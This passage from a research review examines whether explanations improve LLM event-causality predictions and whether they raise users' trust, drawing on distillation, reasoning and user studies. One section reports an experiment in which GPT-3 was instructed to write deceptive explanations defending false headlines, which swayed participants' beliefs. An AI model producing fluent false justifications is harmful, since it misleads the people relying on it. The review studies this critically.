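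Zečević and colleagues prompted LLMs about every pair of variables in six datasets with known graphs, in both directions and with five wordings. GPT-3's F1 ranged from 11 to 47, and its graphs changed noticeably with the wording. GPT-4 scored between 51 and 64 on five of the datasets, although its graphs contained about as many errors as GPT-3's. In the sixth, a burglar alarm leads John or Mary to phone, and GPT-4 replied that it had no information about John or Mary. That answer was sensible because the names alone don't reveal the link, though a network given records of alarms and phone calls might have found it.

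They also tried a program that only looked things up. It compared each possible arrow with a large set of sentences, some stating known causal facts and others stating them backwards, and copied the label of the most similar one. Its graphs were about as good as those from questioning GPT-3. Lookup is therefore enough to get such scores, though this doesn't prove that GPT-3 works that way.

The strong version of the conjecture is harder to defend. After a few worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 questions about short causal chains, including some that replaced real causes with invented words such as "Quab", which it can't have read facts about. However, the prompt stated the links in each chain, so GPT-4 only had to combine them, not discover a cause. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also old models, and newer ones may do better on both kinds of question.

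Memorised test questions also complicate the dispute. On questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 answered 61% correctly and GPT-4 92%, but Zečević and colleagues had put some of their experiments online before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they couldn't establish whether the improvement was real. Researchers can't use METER's check for memorised answers here, because these questions have no passage to leave out. They could instead ask a model about causal links that scientists discovered after it was trained. On those questions, the model would lose any advantage from having memorised the Tübingen pairs or from training on a wide range of text.

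Knowledge from text can help when the measurements fit more than one causal structure. If the data fit both a chain (A → B → C) and a common cause (A ← B → C), an LLM may correctly indicate that B causes A. The user then needs to know that the direction came from the literature and not from the measurements.

Swapping the column headings can show whether an answer came from the names or the numbers. If a user exchanges "altitude" and "temperature" but leaves the numbers in place, an LLM that receives only the names will still answer that altitude causes temperature. AVICI and CSIvA work from the numbers, so any arrow they drew from the first column to the second before the swap would now run from "temperature" to "altitude".

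## Whether explaining makes a model's causal predictions more reliable

Cheng and colleagues claim that better explanations will make ECI models more reliable. Researchers can test this by training one copy of a model with explanations and another without, then comparing their predictions. Training with explanations improved predictions in some of these experiments and worsened them in others. Even where predictions improved, the content of the explanations may not have been the reason.

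### Learning to predict and explain together

Du and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 on e-CARE, their set of two-choice questions with written explanations. One copy learned only to choose the right cause or effect. Another also learned to write the explanation, which counted for a tenth of its training loss. The second copy chose correctly 71.06% of the time, compared with 69.51% for the first. Raters accepted 26.5% of the second copy's explanations, compared with 20.0% for a third copy that learned only to explain.

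The gain in accuracy is small enough that chance might account for it. On 4,264 test questions, 1.55 points is 66 more correct answers. If the two copies had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.695 × 0.305 / 4,264 + 0.711 × 0.289 / 4,264) ≈ 0.0099

or 0.99 points. The gain is about 1.6 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. Because both copies answered the same questions, a sharper test is possible. If they disagreed on 600 questions, for example, the second copy must have been right on 333 of them and the first on 267, a lead of 2.7 standard errors. Du and colleagues don't report how often the copies disagreed.

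The second copy also had more training. The first went through the data three times in batches of 64, and the second five times in batches of 32. With 14,928 training questions, that is about 700 adjustments to the first copy's internal values and 2,300 to the second's. This difference could explain the second copy's higher accuracy even if the explanations had no effect. The explanation can't have improved the answer it came with, because the model writes it only after scoring both options.

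Du and colleagues then attacked both copies by slightly changing the vectors of the input words in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Accuracy fell by 6.40 points for the copy that only predicted and by 5.49 for the one that also explained. The difference is about 39 questions, which the extra training could also have produced. The attack leaves the words themselves unchanged, so it doesn't test how the model would react to a reworded question or a misleading hint.

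In another experiment, training BERT on e-CARE beforehand raised its F1 on EventStoryLine from 66.5 to 68.1. BERT doesn't generate text, so it probably learned from the questions and answers alone.

### ExCAR under attack

The same kind of attack produced a much larger difference when Du and colleagues compared BERT with ExCAR, a system that retrieves intermediate events. BERT's accuracy fell by 9.9 points on COPA and 10.1 on C-COPA, while ExCAR's fell by 0.6 and 0.8.

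The causal strengths that ExCAR displays contributed little to this. With every strength fixed at 0.5, the losses were still only 0.7 and 1.0 points, even though the raters had found those strengths much less reasonable. The version that flattens the retrieved events into a single list lost 1.5 and 1.1 points. Having the extra events in the input seems to be enough, whether or not the system weighs the links between them sensibly. Small changes may also matter less in a longer input, whatever it contains. Adding irrelevant events to BERT's input would test that.

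### Explanations that made predictions worse

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Event Causality Identification with Rationale and Structure-Aware Causal Question Answering*, fine-tuned Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese LLM, on EventStoryLine. For each event, the model had to pick causes and effects from four other events or answer "none of the above". As a separate task, it learned to write a short rationale for the right answer. Another LLM, given the right answers, wrote the rationales used for training. In a third task, the model learned to list the causal links in the text and the words that refer to the same event. In the test, it gave only its answer.

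| What the model learned to write | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 47.31 | 49.93 | 48.58 |
| Answers, and rationales from GPT-3.5 | 45.44 | 58.36 | 51.10 |
| Answers, and rationales from Baichuan2-13B | 44.19 | 47.73 | 45.89 |
| Answers, and rationales from the untrained Baichuan2-7B | 44.60 | 42.16 | 43.35 |
| Answers, and lists of links | 47.37 | 55.35 | 51.05 |
| Answer and rationale in a single output | 36.50 | 23.33 | 28.47 |

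Rationales from GPT-3.5 raised F1 by 2.5 points, while those from the untrained copy of the model lowered it by 5.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unreasonable rationales hurt performance more than reasonable ones improve it. If so, the content of an explanation matters, though the rationales may also have differed in length and style.

The lists of links contain no reasons, yet they helped as much as GPT-3.5's rationales. Some of the gain from rationales may therefore come from giving the model more text about the right answers. The effect of rationales also depended on the weight of the rationale task in training. When it made up 30% of the loss instead of 70%, F1 was 47.70, slightly below the result with answers only.

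In the table, GPT-3.5's rationales raised recall and lowered precision, which suggests that the model had become more likely to report a link. With equal weights for the two tasks, however, both measures rose (to 48.17% precision and 54.31% recall), so a greater tendency to report links doesn't fully explain the rationales' effect.

LLMs can also reason before answering without any extra training. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* concludes that chain-of-thought prompting makes causal hallucination worse. The table shows text-davinci-003's results on EventStoryLine with different prompts. The last column is the hallucination rate, which is accuracy on causal pairs minus accuracy on non-causal pairs.

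| Prompt | Right on causal pairs | Right on non-causal pairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.4% | 67.7% | 6.7 |
| 4 causal and 2 non-causal examples, no reasoning | 92.8% | 38.2% | 54.6 |
| 4 causal and 2 non-causal examples, with reasoning | 97.1% | 41.1% | 56.0 |
| 4 causal and 4 non-causal examples, with reasoning | 86.2% | 48.0% | 38.2 |
| 4 causal and 8 non-causal examples, with reasoning | 76.8% | 62.4% | 14.4 |
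| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 32.8% | 42.4% | −9.6 |

Adding six examples with reasoning to a plain question raises the rate from 6.7 to 56.0. But six examples without reasoning raise it almost as much, and adding reasoning to them improves both accuracies by a few points. Most of the added bias on this dataset therefore seems to come from the examples. The bias shrinks when the prompt includes more non-causal examples.

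On e-CARE's yes/no questions, the reasoning itself seems to have increased the bias. With four causal and two non-causal examples in the prompt, the model was right on 72.7% of the true links and 66.5% of the false ones. With reasoning added, the figures were 84.6% and 51.1%. The examples in the two prompts may have differed, so even this comparison may not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Step-by-step prompting did badly on both kinds of pair. Random "yes" or "no" answers would be right about half the time on at least one kind, so many of the replies probably contained no clear answer. The form of the reasoning may matter, since Zeng and colleagues report that their fixed questions about time, necessity and sufficiency worked better than the reasoning that LLMs produced by themselves.

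### Fine-tuning on long reasoning texts

The largest improvement comes from Zhao and Yan, who trained small models to write their reasoning before the answer. They prepared the training texts as follows:

1. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large reasoning model, wrote two solved examples, one causal and one non-causal.
2. Llama3.1-8B used these as a pattern to write reasoning for the EventStoryLine pairs. Zhao and Yan kept only the texts that reached the right answer.
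3. The small model rewrote each text in its own words. If the new version reached a wrong answer, the original stayed.

After one pass of training on these texts, Qwen2.5-1.5B's hallucination rate fell from 83.54 to 6.26 and its mean accuracy rose from 52.97% to 66.00%. Accuracy on non-causal pairs rose from about 11% to 63%, but accuracy on causal pairs fell from about 95% to 69%, so the trained model missed more of the real causal links.

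A change in the threshold for "yes" would produce part of this pattern even if the model had learned nothing about causes. A model that simply became more reluctant to answer "yes" would do better on non-causal pairs and worse on causal ones. Researchers who study perception use a measure called *d′* ("d-prime") to separate reluctance from the ability to tell two things apart:

*d′* = *z*(share of causal pairs answered "yes") − *z*(share of non-causal pairs answered "yes")

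Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the model can't distinguish causal pairs from non-causal ones. The formula assumes that the model's scores for both kinds of pair follow normal curves with the same spread, so the values below, calculated from Zhao and Yan's results, are only a rough guide.

| Model and training | Right on causal pairs | Right on non-causal pairs | Mean | *d′* |
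|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 95% | 11% | 53.0% | 0.40 |
| Labels only | 90% | 23% | 56.7% | 0.56 |
| Reasoning, not rewritten | 68% | 45% | 56.5% | 0.34 |
| Reasoning, rewritten | 69% | 63% | 66.0% | 0.83 |
| Llama3.2-1B, original | 94% | 17% | 55.6% | 0.60 |
| Labels only | 84% | 27% | 55.7% | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, not rewritten | 64% | 47% | 55.5% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning, rewritten | 68% | 59% | 63.4% | 0.69 |

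Zhao and Yan give two hallucination rates for Qwen without rewriting, 23.39 and 30.39. The table uses the first, but the second would give nearly the same *d′*.

Qwen's *d′* doubled after training on the rewritten texts, so it got better at telling the pairs apart. Llama's rose only from 0.60 to 0.69, and most of the fall in its hallucination rate looks like a change of threshold. Without the rewriting step, both models hallucinated far less than before training but were no better at telling the pairs apart.

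The training data could have caused the change in threshold. About 70% of the texts ended in "no", so the models were trained mostly to give that answer. Zhao and Yan's filter also removed many difficult cases. It kept about 84% of the causal pairs available for training but only 43% of the non-causal ones, presumably because Llama3.1-8B had wrongly answered "yes" to most of the non-causal pairs it removed.

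Zhao and Yan argue that rewriting works because it brings the texts closer to the model's own way of writing. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text higher probability. For Qwen, perplexity fell only from 3.23 to 3.18, while mean accuracy rose by 9.5 points. That drop in perplexity seems too small to explain the gain, though perplexity may be a poor measure of what rewriting changes.

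### A weak comparison with labels

Zhao and Yan's labels-only run seems to have been weak, which may exaggerate the benefit of training on reasoning texts. It left Qwen with a hallucination rate of 66.67, far worse than training with reasoning did. In the ChatGPT evaluation, a BERT classifier trained only on labels was right on 59.5% of the causal pairs in EventStoryLine and 83.6% of the non-causal ones. Its mean of 71.6% is higher than Qwen's 66.0% with reasoning, although BERT is older and much smaller. The two studies may have split the data differently.

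The amount of training text may be part of the reason. A label gives the model one word to learn from, while the longest reasoning texts averaged 482 tokens (words or parts of words). Zhao and Yan's program also packed several short examples into one training sequence. If it did this in the labels-only run, the model would have been adjusted far fewer times in its single pass through the data.

In a preliminary test on four topics, Zhao and Yan varied the length of the reasoning. Qwen's hallucination rate was 59.79 with texts averaging 242 tokens, 34.68 with texts averaging 317 and 30.60 with texts averaging 482. Zhao and Yan attribute the drop to the fuller explanations and additional steps in the longer texts. However, Qwen2.5-7B generated the shortest texts and Llama3.1-8B the others, so the source model and the content changed along with the length. A lower hallucination rate also doesn't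 show that Qwen distinguished the pairs more accurately.

To check whether the models had learned to judge causes, Zhao and Yan added a false claim to each question, stating that causal pairs weren't causally linked or that non-causal pairs were. Qwen's mean accuracy fell only from 66.00% to 63.08%, dropping about 5 points on causal pairs and 1 on non-causal ones. This is encouraging, but they tested only the models trained on reasoning, and the original model might have ignored the claim too. Training on thousands of questions in one format may also teach a model to disregard anything unusual in the prompt.

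The results on other datasets are better evidence that the training generalizes. Without further training, Qwen's mean accuracy rose from 51.53% to 66.79% on Causal-TimeBank and from 52.50% to 64.92% on MAVEN-ERE. It also rose from 59.76% to 69.85% on EventStoryLine pairs whose events are in different sentences.

The trained model is still unreliable for users. Zhao and Yan's version of Causal-TimeBank has 298 causal pairs and 7,358 non-causal ones. At the accuracies they report, the trained model would answer "yes" to about 216 of the causal pairs and 2,860 of the non-causal ones, so only 7% of its "yes" answers would be correct, compared with 4% for the original model.

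### Wrong, shuffled and filler explanations

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) tested whether the content of an explanation matters by damaging the explanations and training again. The experiments used three small models and three sets of commonsense questions. Mistral-7B wrote the explanations, and the small models learned to write them before or after the answer. The table averages results over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

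| What the small model learned to write | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.9% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then explanation | 73.2% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 72.0% |
| Answer, then a few key words from the explanation | 74.2% |

Explanations helped most when they came after the answer, where they couldn't affect it directly. In that position, their word order made little difference, and a few important words worked as well as the whole text. Wadhwa and colleagues chose these words with integrated gradients. Words chosen with word2vec, an older method for measuring similarity between words, brought no gain. The explanations seem to have helped by supplying the right words to link each question to its answer, without the model having to follow an argument.

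The GPT-2 model that learned to predict and explain on e-CARE also wrote its explanations after choosing, so its small gain may not require any understanding of causal mechanisms. But placing the explanation last doesn't always help, since Baichuan2-7B did very badly when it had to write an answer and a rationale in a single output.

When the explanation came before the answer, as in Zhao and Yan's training, shuffling its words sharply reduced accuracy. This isn't clear evidence that the models needed the argument, because they had to write a jumble of words before answering and probably often failed to give an answer. On one dataset with only two options, they scored between 21% and 45%, worse than guessing.

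Wadhwa and colleagues also put meaningless filler tokens before the answer to test whether GPT-2 just needed more computation. Adding up to about 11 tokens improved its accuracy, but adding more eventually lowered it. Filler never helped as much as real explanations, so extra computation can account for only part of their benefit.

Well-formed reasoning about the wrong problem is a better test than a jumble of words. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models from scratch on formal problems, using reasoning steps unrelated to the problem being solved. These models did about as well as models trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Such tasks differ greatly from news reports, but the result shows that a gain from training on reasoning doesn't prove that the model learned to reason as the text describes.

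*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports that solved examples in a prompt still helped after the researchers swapped the explanations between them. Inaccurate or irrelevant statements within the explanations lowered performance much more than swapping them did.

Checking only the final answer, as Zhao and Yan did when they selected their texts, won't remove all the bad reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, invalid reasoning accompanied 0.5% of the correct answers to problems with 15 operations and 31.6% of those to problems with 23. A yes/no question is even easier to get right for a bad reason. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding correct answers instead of having it imitate a text. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers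 have hardly tried this method on causal tasks. It would have the same weakness if the reward depended only on the final answer.

None of these control experiments used pairs of events, and there don't seem to be any published ones for ECI. Zhao and Yan's set-up would suit them well. A researcher could train the same model on the same pairs, with the same number of adjustments, but replace the reasoning with one of these:

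- fluent reasoning of equal length about a different pair with the same label, to test whether the model needs reasoning about the events in question;
- reasoning with the right verdict but a false mechanism, such as a flood in the Iranian villages, to test whether the explanation has to be true;
- filler of equal length, to test the effect of extra computation;
- the label alone, to test the effect of extra training.

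A researcher could test the effect of the threshold without any training, by raising the probability required for a "yes" until the original Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted only 69% of the causal pairs, like the trained model. If its *d′* stayed at 0.40, it would then be right on about 46% of the non-causal pairs. The trained model was right on 63%, so the higher threshold would account for about two thirds of the improvement on those pairs.

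## Whether explanations raise users' trust, and whether that trust is deserved

Cheng and colleagues also expect explanations to make users trust ECI models more. More trust would help users only if the models deserved it. Users of a model that hallucinates causal links as often as the original Qwen2.5-1.5B would be better off trusting its "yes" answers less.

### How people respond to causal accounts

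Giving a reason, even a bad one, can make a claim more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research in which poor explanations changed what people did and believed.

People also overestimate how well they understand causes. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil tested this:

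1. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, linking the steps in a causal chain.
3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their own understanding higher before they wrote their explanations than afterwards, an effect called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The illusion was stronger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

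Explanations from other people can produce a similar illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people who watch an explainer video are especially prone to overestimate how much they understood. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes a similar point about search engines and AI. People may feel they know whatever they can easily look up, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they consider the source authoritative.

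An analyst who reads that the houses in the Iranian villages fell on the residents may feel that she understands how the ten people died. If she wrote out the steps herself, she would have to ask what time the earthquake struck, who was indoors and whether anyone died elsewhere. A ready-made explanation lets her skip these questions, even though the prediction could be wrong on any of them.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion between knowing how to operate a device and knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who uses an ECI system every day could easily come to feel she knows how it reaches its answers.

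In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) found that on familiar topics, people given a causal model could make worse choices than people given no information. They pointed out that earlier research had tested whether algorithms find the right causes, but not whether the results help people decide.

Earlier experiments had suggested that people use causal models well, but *Less is more* explains that those experiments used unfamiliar relationships, such as which fertiliser makes a plant bloom. People already have beliefs about more familiar subjects, such as exercise, stress and mental health.

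*Causal information changes how we reason* investigated why familiarity matters. Its participants relied on their own experience and their sense of which actions were feasible, as well as on the diagram or text. They were more likely to reason logically with no information than with a diagram, and a perceived conflict between the diagram and their beliefs may have led to worse choices. The study also cites a finding that people made better decisions when they saw only the relevant causal paths. A long chain of events from ExCAR might therefore confuse an economist more than it would a beginner, even if every link were correct.

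### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 1 to 10 in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Danry and colleagues asked six questions about the AI's ability, benevolence and integrity.

Researchers measure reliance by what users do. The simplest measure is how often a user's final answer agrees with the model's, but this counts cases in which the user would have given the same answer anyway. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a two-step procedure. Participants give their own answer, see the AI's suggestion, and then give a final answer. If the AI disagrees and they switch, they have relied on it. The procedure may itself reduce reliance, because people can become attached to an answer they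 have already given. Participants who took longer over their first answer were less likely to switch.

Trust and reliance can differ. Kraft and colleagues cite research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it in practice.

To tell whether users' trust is deserved, researchers have to measure separately how often users accept the model's right suggestions and how often they accept its wrong ones. They can't learn this from trust ratings or from the overall rate at which users switch to the model's suggestions. A good explanation makes users accept more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones.

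In the invented example below, an analyst checks 100 yes/no causal predictions, of which 60 are right. She accepts or reverses each one, so her final answer is correct if she accepts a right prediction or reverses a wrong one.

| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Informative explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Right predictions accepted, of 60 | 42 | 54 | 54 |
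| Wrong predictions accepted, of 40 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| All predictions accepted | 62 | 86 | 66 |
| Correct final answers | 62 | 62 | 82 |

The persuasive explanations raise her trust rating by two points, and she accepts 86 predictions instead of 62. Of the 24 additional predictions she accepts, 12 are right and 12 are wrong, so her accuracy stays at 62%. The informative explanations raise her accuracy by 20 percentage points but don't change her trust rating. Researchers who measured only trust would conclude that the persuasive explanations were better.

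The effect of persuasion on the analyst's accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If she accepts the same shares of right and wrong predictions as before, but the model is right 80 times out of 100, persuasive explanations raise her accuracy from 66% to 76%. If the model is right only 40 times, they lower it from 58% to 48%. This may help explain a 2021 result that Kraft and colleagues attribute to Bansal and colleagues: explanations helped only when the AI did better than people working alone. Explanations that only made people agree with the AI more often would produce that pattern.

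### Sleep specialists and an explained network

Kraft and colleagues tested explanations on eight professionals who analyse sleep recordings. The professionals marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in signals such as brain activity, breathing and pulse. Each worked on about 12 hours of recordings, sometimes alone and sometimes with a neural network that suggested where arousals began.

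The opaque version of the network showed only its suggestions, while the explained version also showed its confidence, its threshold for suggesting an arousal, and attribution scores for the signals. Participants used each version twice, once from the start and once to check marks they had already made on their own.

At the end, the eight participants rated their trust in the opaque version at 7.3 on average and in the explained version at 8.8. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, so they trusted the explained network slightly more than themselves. They also found the explained version more useful (9.0 compared with 7.4) and more enjoyable (9.0 compared with 7.0). With so few participants, a few enthusiasts could account for much of the 1.5-point gap in trust. The explained version also included several features besides the attribution scores, and any of them could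 have raised trust.

The performance results depend on who decides what counts as an arousal. Kraft and colleagues first used a consensus of nine experts, who were the eight participants and the person who had annotated these recordings for the dataset used to train the network.

| Measured against the experts' consensus | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
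| Professionals checking their marks with the network | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Network alone | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.96 |

With the network's help, the professionals found more real arousals but also marked more false ones, and their F1 score didn't change. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on average, the professionals couldn't reliably tell the network's right suggestions from its wrong ones. These results combine the explained and opaque versions of the network. The professionals generally added more marks with the explained version, and they rarely deleted any with either.

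The network's help raised the professionals' F1 from 0.42 to 0.56, measured against the annotations in its training dataset, where a single expert had labelled each recording. The network alone scored 0.70. It had learned that dataset's style of annotation, and the professionals using it picked up some of that style. An ECI model could influence its users similarly. If its training labels treated enabling conditions as causes, users who trusted it might start to do so too.

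Kraft and colleagues report that when participants used the network to check their own marks, the explained version improved performance by about 30% over the opaque one. They measured performance here as the participants' F1 divided by the network's own F1 on the same recording. The participants' F1 rose by only 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. The rest of the 30% arose because the network did worse on the recording used with the explained version (0.66) than on the one used with the opaque version (0.75). When participants had the network's help from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58). Each condition used a different recording, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recordings.

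One participant estimated that the network had marked 95% of arousals correctly. Only 35% of its marks were right by the consensus, and 62% by the training standard. While checking with the network, this participant added mostly its suggestions, and the number of false marks rose from 156 to 236. In a later session with the opaque version, the same participant looked only at the places the network suggested. Measured by the total number of arousals in the training annotations, this was the best result any participant achieved in that condition. The strategy worked because the network happened to do well on that recording, but it gave the participant no way to notice if the network had done badly.

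Users can also misjudge how much time explanations save. One participant said that scoring went much faster with the explained version. It did when help was available from the start, but checking existing marks took the participant about twice as long with explanations. Across the group, sessions with explanations took about twice as long as sessions without them.

### Switching to the AI's answer

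Spillner and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 283 participants. Each participant looked at data about 15 university students, including grades and tuition debts, and predicted whether each student would drop out, both before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw which facts had contributed most to the AI's suggestion, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched 42.9% of the time. The table shows how often they switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

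| Group | Switched to a right suggestion | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% | 14 points |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

People without AI experience who read text explanations accepted right and wrong suggestions almost equally often. They also had the highest rate of *overtrust*, which is Spillner and colleagues' term for a form of false trust in which someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Experience with AI made people somewhat less likely to be misled by text explanations, but not by bar charts, which led experienced participants to switch to wrong suggestions slightly more often than to right ones.

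Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a doctor with little medical experience may still know a lot about AI. The same people could also gain most from good advice and lose most from bad advice.

Spillner and colleagues estimate that text explanations multiplied participants' odds of switching by 6.5. They describe this as making participants 6.5 times as likely to switch, but the change in probability is smaller. A 40% chance of switching, for example, would rise to about 81%. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 21.7.

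The comparison between text and no explanation is also weak because the two groups took part in different rounds. Participants who saw no explanation were in an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance. Those who saw text or bar charts were in a later round, which used a real model and SHAP explanations. The AI's mistakes may have differed between the rounds, and some may have been more tempting to accept than others. The analysis was also exploratory. Spillner and colleagues undertook it after noticing that participants read the explanations less carefully than the researchers had assumed.

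In the later round, one of the explanations contained a hidden instruction, and 87% of participants missed it. The AI agreed with participants' first answers in that case, which may be why so few read on. Text explanations did hold people's attention for longer, and final decisions took about four times as long as with no explanation. But the people who found the text most convincing were very bad at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, so the extra reading doesn't seem to have helped them much.

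Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% for their first answers to 72.3% for their final ones. Someone who accepted every AI suggestion would have scored 73%, so on average, having a person check the suggestions was no more accurate than using the AI alone.

### Reasons for false claims

The explanations in the dropout study described why a model had made its prediction. Danry and colleagues studied explanations that argue that the answer is correct. LLMs usually write this kind when asked why one event caused another.

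In one study, researchers gave GPT-3 true and false news headlines and had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...", which produced an honest and a deceptive explanation for each headline. They kept good-quality explanations for 28 headlines and did the same for 28 trivia statements. Each of the 1,192 participants rated 20 items from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. Half of the participants saw only the verdicts, and the others also saw the explanations.

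| Effect on belief, in points on the 5-point scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict by itself | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the wrong verdicts more convincing for both kinds of headline. But the verdict alone accounts for about 70% of the combined effect of verdict and explanation in each case, so removing the explanations would leave most of it.

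Participants who trusted the AI more were more influenced by its verdicts when it gave no explanation, but the additional effect of an explanation didn't depend reliably on trust. Explanations can therefore increase reliance even among people who say they distrust the system. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking didn't reliably protect participants from deceptive explanations, and those who said they knew more about a false headline's subject were slightly more inclined to believe it after reading one.

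Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty and emotion may be the reason. Some of the difference may have a simpler cause, the limits of the rating scale. If a participant correctly rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three.

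Participants did notice some bad arguments. They believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation didn't logically support the verdict, even if its statements were true. For a headline about Newsmax planning to expand, for example, one explanation was that the network supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager, neither of which establishes that it planned to expand.

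Many explanations of false causal links have the same flaw. A careful reader might reject the argument that booking the man into jail caused his release on bail. An explanation that houses fell on the residents would be harder to reject. It would establish the link if it were true, so the reader would have to check the facts instead of the logic.

GPT-3 is an old model, and newer ones probably write more persuasive explanations. The researchers also instructed it to defend false claims, whereas an ECI model makes mistakes without being told to. But a reader who can't see the instruction sees much the same thing in both cases, a wrong answer with a fluent explanation.

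### Averages across many studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. They conclude that explanations contribute to trust but aren't the main influence on it. Their analysis supports Cheng and colleagues' claim much better than the literature review Cheng and colleagues cited. But it shows only that explanations and trust tend to go together, and trust can increase just as much when the answers are wrong.

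The effect on trust also varies around the average with the kind of system and explanation. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) cites earlier studies in which explanations had no effect on trust for recommendations and news, and others in which they raised trust for chatbots. Kraft and colleagues cite a review of medical studies in which clear, clinically relevant explanations often raised clinicians' trust, while ambiguous or very technical ones could lower it.

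Schuff and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict what a system will do, since users who can predict a model's mistakes can avoid relying on it when it is wrong. In an experiment with 200 people and a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, they varied the explanations and how randomly the program behaved. Explanations changed how predictable participants found the program, but not how often they predicted its output correctly. More randomness made their predictions worse, but they did not find the program less predictable. Participants who trusted the program more tended to predict its output less accurately.

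Schuff and colleagues cite a study of stock price predictions in which explanations helped people judge whether the model was right. They also cite one on image recognition in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy. The second result suggests that people judge a system partly by whether its explanations look sensible. That habit will mislead users of a causal model if its explanations sound sensible whether or not the causal link is real.

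### Evidence from other tasks

None of these experiments asked people to judge explained causal predictions, so their results may not carry over to ECI. In their 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues list 30 benchmarks for causal questions about texts, all of which test the model's own ability. They point out a lack of tests of whether that ability improves decisions by people or other AI systems.

Explanations probably create more false trust in causal predictions than they did in the tasks in these experiments. The illusion of explanatory depth is particularly strong for causal mechanisms. LLMs also make most of their mistakes by asserting links that don't exist, and they can usually find a plausible mechanism for such a link. It is harder to write a convincing explanation of why two events are unrelated, so explanations may push users towards accepting a causal link more than towards rejecting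 one.

With a plain question, only about 28% of GPT-4o-mini's "yes" answers on EventStoryLine were right. To estimate roughly how many mistakes text explanations could add, suppose an analyst without AI experience would have answered "no" to 100 pairs for which the model says "yes", and that 28 of these pairs are real causal links. If the explanations persuade her as often as they did the inexperienced participants in the dropout study, she will accept about 21 of the real links and 53 of the false ones. She will then make about 60 mistakes, including the 7 real links she still rejects, compared with 28 if she had ignored the model.

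The switching rates come from a different task, and an analyst may be harder to persuade about news reports than about other people's grades. But the calculation is probably too favorable to the model in one respect, because the answers an analyst doubts are likely to be wrong more often than the rest.

### Should explanations aim at trust at all?

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop trying to build trust by explaining black-box networks after the fact. They define such an explanation as a second, simpler model of the network, or a set of importance scores. If an explanation matched the network's computation completely, they argue, people could understand the network directly, and the network would no longer be a black box. They conclude that any explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness,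 so users have no good reason to base their trust on it.

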